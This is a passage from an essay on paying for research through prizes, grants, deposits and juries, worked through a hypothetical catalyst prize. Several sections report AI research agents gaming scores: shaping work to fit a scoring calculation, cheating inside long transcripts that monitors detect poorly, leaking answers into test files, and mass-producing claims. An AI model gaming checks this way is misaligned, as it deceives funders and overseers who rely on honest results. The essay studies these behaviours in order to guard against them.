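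A retest costs money, but only the leading entries need one. The buyer can also decide at random whether to make an expensive check. Saig and colleagues show that in theory this could cost almost nothing if the buyer checked very rarely and promised an enormous payment whenever a check went well. No buyer can promise unlimited sums, but the researchers also find that random checks can save money even if the buyer never pays more after a check than it would have paid without one. The foundation would then pay most claims in full, and pay less when a check found a fault.

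A retest doesn't help when both tests share the same fault, as Anthropic found with its withheld problems. The Coating team's material would pass a second one-hour test as easily as the first. *Aligning Autoresearch*, a study from Meta (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), points out that an agent may know how a program calculates the score even when it cannot see the test data, and can shape its work to fit that calculation.

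Reading the record of the work is a possible check on cheating, but AI models are not yet good at it. Li and colleagues collected 169 research-agent transcripts that contained cheating and asked other models to find the exact commands responsible. A typical transcript had 264 commands, one of them a cheat. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored about 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cheats and false alarms. The researchers had inserted the cheating themselves in 128 of the transcripts, so models might do better or worse at finding cheating that agents do on their own.

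Independent replication is a stronger test because someone else repeats the work. Everyday Scientist's *end grant writing; award prizes for papers instead* (2026), a blog post, proposes paying half of a prize when a paper appears and splitting the other half equally between the authors and the replicators after a replication. With a $400,000 prize, the authors would get $200,000 at once and $100,000 later, and the replicators would get $100,000. The replicators would still be paid if an honest replication failed, because otherwise they would have a financial reason to confirm any result they were given.

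Researchers who published a false paper would keep $200,000 under this scheme, so the first half still needs a careful committee. Nobody has tried the scheme. The post suggests converting 20 percent of two American science agencies' funding in suitable fields and evaluating the results after five years.

### Paying later, or in stages

Because some faults take time to appear, the foundation could pay $300,000 when a catalyst passes the laboratory test and another $700,000 if it still works after a year in a factory. The Oxide team, whose material clogs because of a sulphur impurity, and the Coating team would then each receive $300,000 instead of $1 million.

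Delaying payment raises the funder's costs, because research teams usually pay more to raise money than funders do. Suppose a team's investors want a return of 15 percent a year, and the foundation's savings earn 5 percent. The foundation would have to promise about $2.01 million in five years to match $1 million paid to the team today. It would need to set aside $1.58 million now to cover that promise, so the delay raises the cost by 58 percent. Clancy and colleagues warn that delay can also lower the chance of success, because the teams that cannot afford to wait may be the ones with the best ideas.

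Milestone payments reduce the problem by giving teams some money as they complete each stage. Completed stages also give private investors some evidence about the team. NASA turned to milestones for its space station deliveries after legal challenges led it to withdraw an earlier contract with Kistler Aerospace. SpaceX's later success is encouraging, but stages of spacecraft development are easier to specify than most stages of research. A government agency may also be unable to promise a distant payment, because its budget often expires first. Clancy and colleagues suggest that an outside organisation could hold the money.

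### Making the buyer pay part of the price

A product can meet every technical requirement and still be of little use. *Creating Markets for New Vaccines Part II* (Kremer, 2000) proposed that donors subsidise vaccines for poor countries, but that the countries be required to pay something too. Their willingness to pay would show that they found the vaccine useful in local conditions.

The foundation could pay half the price of the first catalysts that factories buy. A factory manager who has to pay the other half will probably ask how long the material lasts, even if the foundation didn't. Someone would have to check that the manufacturer was not secretly refunding the factories their half.

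Co-payments will lead some buyers who would benefit to wait or refuse. In *Advance Market Commitments*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) look back on the pneumococcal vaccine commitment they helped to design. They consider a co-payment an important test when a product is far from existing, but perhaps unnecessary for a vaccine whose characteristics are already known. India did not adopt the vaccine until 2017. If lower co-payments had brought India or other countries in sooner, the programme would probably have saved many more lives.

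If donors pay extra for each dose, a company with no competitors can build a small factory and still collect the whole fund, only more slowly. To guard against this, the donors tied each company's share of the fund to the supply it promised. GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, 15 percent of the expected need of 200 million, so each was entitled to 15 percent of the $1.5 billion, or $225 million.

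### Expert juries

A jury can notice what a fixed test leaves out. If the catalyst crumbles in front of the jurors, they can refuse the prize whatever the one-hour yield was. Judging takes up their time, and it makes the result somewhat less predictable for the teams, as the finalists in the food competition discovered. Delaney adds that entrants may learn to look good to the judges instead of doing good work.

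Expert judgement is also noisy. According to *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026), experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, found substantial noise in reviewers' decisions even before AI increased the number of papers. In the paper's model, a moderate rise in noise lowers the quality of accepted papers by 14 percent. Noise badly affects a journal that accepts one paper in ten because most of its decisions are close.

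Juries would have more time if they did only the work that needs human judgment. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) proposes that scientists submit a 1,500-word brief with a machine-verifiable appendix of any length. People would judge whether the work was worth doing, and AI models would check the experimental record. For the catalyst, engineers could decide whether a material would be useful while a program checked the measurements. This division is sensible, but it relies on models to catch cheating in long records.

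The prize with ten successive juries, which a reader proposed in reply to Delaney, would have the same work judged again each year as more evidence came in. A new jury each year from 2028 to 2037 would award $10 million for work done in 2027. With later years' work added, total payments would rise from $10 million in 2028 to $100 million in 2037, then fall back to $10 million in 2046. A catalyst that impressed everybody in 2028 but failed in 2030 would win little after that. Teams would also find it hard to flatter future jurors, who would not yet have been chosen.

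Using several juries in succession makes it more likely that the best work gets paid, but does not by itself raise the average payment. Suppose each jury has a 60 percent chance of recognising the best work. That work would receive $60 million on average from one jury with $100 million, and the same from ten juries with $10 million each. With ten juries, the risk that it gets nothing falls from 40 percent to about 1 in 10,000 if they judge independently. The average payment rises only if later juries know more than earlier ones, which they probably would for research whose value becomes clear slowly.

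The scheme would need 100 jury decisions. The late payments would also do little to finance the work, since $10 million paid in 2037 is worth about $2.5 million in 2027 to a team whose investors want a 15 percent annual return. The reader who proposed the scheme thinks its success depends entirely on choosing the jurors and getting them to describe what they would reward. This would be easier with jurors who had already published their views.

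### Awards after the fact and impact certificates

Funders who give awards for past work don't have to define success in advance, so these awards suit discoveries that nobody knew to ask for. Everyday Scientist proposes that some committees look for valuable papers, up to five years old, that earlier committees missed. However, a team hoping for a future award still needs other money to pay its staff while it does the work.

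An impact certificate is meant to fix this. It entitles its owner to whatever a later funder pays for a piece of work. Suppose the foundation announces that it will buy certificates for catalysts that have proved useful, and an investor thinks a team has a 40 percent chance of earning $3 million this way. Ignoring the delay, the certificate is worth $1.2 million to the investor, so the team could sell it to fund a $1 million project. The investor bears the loss if the project fails.

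The certificate does not make the eventual judgement more accurate, and it adds a new danger because its price cannot fall below zero. A project with an even chance of doing $2 million of good or $4 million of harm does $1 million of harm on average. But if the funder pays for the full benefit, the certificate pays $2 million half the time and nothing otherwise, so investors would value it at $1 million. A funder could refuse to buy certificates for projects that were reckless when they began, but it would have to announce this early and keep to it even when such a project turned out very well.

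Such markets have had little testing, so the case for them is mostly theoretical. They seem best suited to research that can fail without hurting anyone.

### Prizes for shared partial results

Smaller prizes for results that teams publish can reduce secrecy and duplicated work, as they did in the Vesuvius Challenge. Clancy and colleagues recommend rewarding early stages when the knowledge spreads to everyone and whoever produced it cannot sell it.

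Delaney would also pay for promising failures. Suppose a failed catalyst trial costs $10,000 and five other teams would otherwise repeat it. Publishing the failure saves them $50,000, so a $15,000 reward is good value. But an AI agent could submit failure reports on thousands of materials that nobody would have tried, and each would be just as convincing. The foundation should pay only for failures on a list of plausible materials, or ask the other teams which reports saved them work. It also has to split its budget among more prizes, and write and check a proxy for each.

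### Combining a grant with a smaller prize

A funder that doubts its measure can simply let less money depend on it. In the ten-team example, where an attempt costs $1 million, the funder could replace its $3 million prize with a $500,000 grant and a $1.5 million prize. The team with a 60 percent chance of success would expect to gain

$500,000 + 0.60 × $1.5 million − $1 million = $400,000

and would enter. A team with a 5 percent chance would expect to lose $425,000 and stay out. The funder spends $1.4 million on average instead of $1.8 million, or about $2.3 million per solution instead of $3 million. The strong team risks losing $500,000 instead of $1 million. By the multitask argument, it also has less reason to neglect work that the prize leaves out.

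Sayed and Snyder reach a similar conclusion in a more general model, in which the funder does not know any team's costs or chances of success. Outside some extreme cases, the cheapest way to reach a given chance of success includes some pull funding, and often some push funding too. Grants alone are cheaper than prizes alone when the funder needs success to be very likely or has few teams to choose from, while prizes alone are cheaper when there are many teams and a modest chance of success is enough.

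Their model assumes that a team given a grant does the research. In practice the team may not, so the funder has to check the spending. Sayed and Snyder mention an American programme that spent $60 million on a malaria vaccine and suffered from theft and diversion of funds. Checking is more important when AI makes attempts cheap, since a $500,000 grant would attract every team if an attempt cost only $10,000.

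The real examples are encouraging but don't isolate the effect of the mixture. The Serum Institute of India, which made the third vaccine to qualify under the pneumococcal commitment, received substantial push funding as well as the promise of subsidised sales.

### Deposits against false claims

None of these remedies stops people from submitting bad claims in bulk. Suppose a false claim to a $1 million prize costs $10,000 to make, and the funder's check passes it 20 percent of the time. The claimant expects to gain

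0.20 × $1,000,000 − $10,000 = $190,000

so it is worth submitting as many as possible. Now suppose each claimant has to put down a deposit *D*, which the funder returns if the claim passes and keeps if it fails. The expected gain is now

0.20 × $1,000,000 − 0.80*D* − $10,000

which is negative if *D* is more than $190,000 / 0.80, or $237,500. In general,

deposit > (chance of passing × prize − cost of a claim) / (1 − chance of passing)

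This deposit is a serious obstacle to an honest team without much money. A small laboratory with $50,000 in savings might have a genuine catalyst that would pass the check 90 percent of the time. Leaving aside the research it has already paid for, it would expect to gain about $866,000 by entering, but it could not afford the deposit. A rich company whose catalyst had only a 30 percent chance of passing would still expect to gain about $124,000, so it would enter while the laboratory with the better catalyst was kept out. A lender might help the laboratory if it could tell that the catalyst was genuine.

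Returning the deposit to anyone who made an honest mistake would be kinder, but people who knowingly submit false claims will say they made honest mistakes too. If the funder believes half of those it catches, it has to double the deposit to $475,000.

Better checking helps much more. The table gives the deposit at which a false claim to the $1 million prize breaks even.

| Chance that a false claim passes | Deposit if a claim costs $10,000 | Deposit if a claim costs $100 |
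|---|---|---|
| 20% | $237,500 | $249,900 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $111,000 |
| 5% | $42,100 | $52,500 |
| 1% | None | $10,000 |

Cutting a false claim's chance of passing from 20 to 5 percent reduces the deposit by more than four-fifths. Adding a second check with the same 20 percent error rate would reduce it even further if the two checks' errors were independent, since only 4 percent of false claims would pass both. The funder would run the second check only on claims that had passed the first. When AI makes false claims cheaper, the deposit hardly changes if the check is poor. But if the check fails 99 percent of false claims, the funder now needs a deposit of $10,000 where it used to need none.

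*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) gives a broader reason to invest in checking. In its model of peer review, weak researchers can imitate strong ones more readily as research becomes easier to produce. Beyond some point, the amount of verified knowledge can fall even if editors assign reviewers as well as possible, and reviewers then spend less time because their work achieves less. Better verification and better early screening help, and so can a submission fee that depends on how ambitious the paper is.

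Deposits already exist for reports of software flaws, though they are much smaller. Cohen, in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, suggests about $100, after a flood of poor AI reports took up engineers' time at Cohen's company. That is about enough to remove the expected profit from a bad report that costs $1 to produce and has a 1 percent chance of winning a $10,000 reward.

Existing programmes differ mainly in how they treat honest mistakes. Under Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions*, submitters get their deposit back if a report is honest but invalid, and lose it if the report is spam or exaggerates the severity. Code4rena's *Bounties* sets a deposit of 25 USDC (about $25 in digital currency), which submitters lose if the report is invalid. Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, charges a small non-refundable fee. It is unclear how many good reports these rules deter.

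A deposit also gives the sponsor a reason to reject good claims. With 100 entrants, a sponsor that kept every $237,500 deposit would collect $23.75 million. Cohen worries about sham bounties that exist only to collect deposits. One reader suggested giving forfeited deposits to charity. An independent organisation could also hold the deposits and decide disputes.

A plain entry fee is simpler, but it selects the people who value an attempt most. Fourie points out in *The Price of Submission* that these people need not have the best science. Fourie found that 113 of 500 leading economics journals charge for submission, and 88 reported waivers for authors in low-income countries. Cotton (2013), in *Submission Fees and Response Times in Academic Publishing*, concludes that combining moderate fees with moderate delays works best when authors differ in their ability to pay or wait.

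Some designs avoid burdening entrants who have little money. IJCAI-ECAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) describes an AI conference that charges $100 per paper but waives the fee if none of the paper's authors appears on another submission. GitHub (2026) reserves its best rewards, including at least $30,000 for a critical flaw, for people who have already found something valuable, such as one critical flaw or seven minor ones. Newcomers pay nothing to take part, but they start with lower rewards.

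A limit on entries makes people choose their best work. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) finds that a fee high enough to produce the same amount of reviewing as a limit can exclude some authors entirely. But a limit treats someone with ten excellent papers the same as someone with one. For a catalyst prize, the foundation would also have to stop one company from entering under ten names.

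### Who should write the measure

In all these designs, someone still has to decide what to measure. Support contracts that count a customer's silence as success show why the contractor is a poor choice. Kremer and colleagues warn that companies may lobby for specifications that fit their own product and exclude their rivals'. They suggest that several groups design commitments for different products and compete for the funding.

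AI agents can now write tests, and in their AutoBenchmark study, published in October 2026, Li and colleagues examined how good these tests are. Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 designed benchmarks of ten tasks each for AI research agents. Muse Spark and a weaker Meta model attempted the tasks, and Muse Spark used the results to revise them over ten rounds, trying to make them harder without making them unfair.

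Claude Opus 5, which took no part in the design, scored 98.0 out of 100 on a benchmark that the agent designed alone. A test this easy is nearly useless for telling strong models apart. The same model scored 65.9 on a benchmark for which people wrote detailed instructions and chose the source material.

These two benchmarks covered different subjects because the agent working alone chose its own. Its result also came from a single run. A fairer comparison keeps the subject the same. When the subject was whether a scientist's reply answers a reviewer's criticism, Claude Opus 5 scored 83.1 on the benchmark whose designer got one sentence of direction from people and 65.9 on the one whose designer got detailed direction. When the subject was avoiding research ideas that had already failed, the scores were 90.7 and 84.4. Each benchmark had only ten tasks, so the smaller difference could easily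 be chance. People supplied both the instructions and the sources, so it is unclear which helped more.

An agent designing a test could lower solvers' scores by setting impossible tasks, so Li and colleagues had an AI reviewer check each version. The reviewer rejected one version that had the lowest score so far because it judged the tasks infeasible. It also found answers that had leaked into files the solvers could read. But the reviewer was the same model as the designer, so both may have missed the same problems.

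The study is small, but it suggests that people should do more than state a general aim. "Find a durable catalyst" is about as general as the single sentence of direction in the study. The engineers who will run the factory could specify the impurities, the temperature and the hours of use, and they have reason to be thorough because they will have to deal with anything they leave out. Before announcing the prize, the foundation could have AI agents try to reach 80 percent with a useless material. Agents are good at finding loopholes, and it is much cheaper to find one before a million dollars depends on it.

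The measure will still need changes later. PHTI's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), a report on a workshop about paying for AI in medicine, recommends that payments adapt as evidence arrives. A research funder can do this fairly if it announces its review dates and applies new terms only to work that has not yet begun.

### Matching the payment to the problem

*AI Agents and Consulting Service Pricing* (2026) suggests linking payment to performance when a client can measure an outcome, attribute it to the work and verify it. Clancy and colleagues add that a grant or contract is usually better if the funder already knows who can do the work, even when the result is easy to check.

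How well paying for results works also depends on how mature the technology is. In 2007 an American law required fuel suppliers to use growing amounts of biofuel. Ethanol from corn, which companies already knew how to make, met its targets through 2022. Ethanol from the fibrous parts of plants still needed scientific advances and fell far short. Guaranteed demand was enough to get factories built, but it could not make up for the missing research, which grants might have supported.

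| Kind of problem | Suitable payment | Reason | When to pay for effort instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact check**, such as a formal proof | A prize or bounty open to anyone | Rejecting a false claim costs almost nothing | The funder knows who can solve it, or wants an explanation more than a proof |
| **Noisy score**, such as a laboratory yield | A grant with a modest prize, paid after an independent retest | A large prize would reward luck and tricks as well as good work | The score misses important work that researchers would do unprompted |
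| **Delayed result**, such as a drug or a durable catalyst | Milestone payments, then a final payment or subsidy that depends on real use | Teams need money before anyone can know whether the work succeeded | The result is decades away, or each stage is too uncertain to specify |
| **Judgement only**, such as a new theory or a policy idea | Grants or salaries for capable people, perhaps with small jury awards later | Nobody can write terms that would settle a dispute | Usually, because a large award would mostly reward pleasing the jury |
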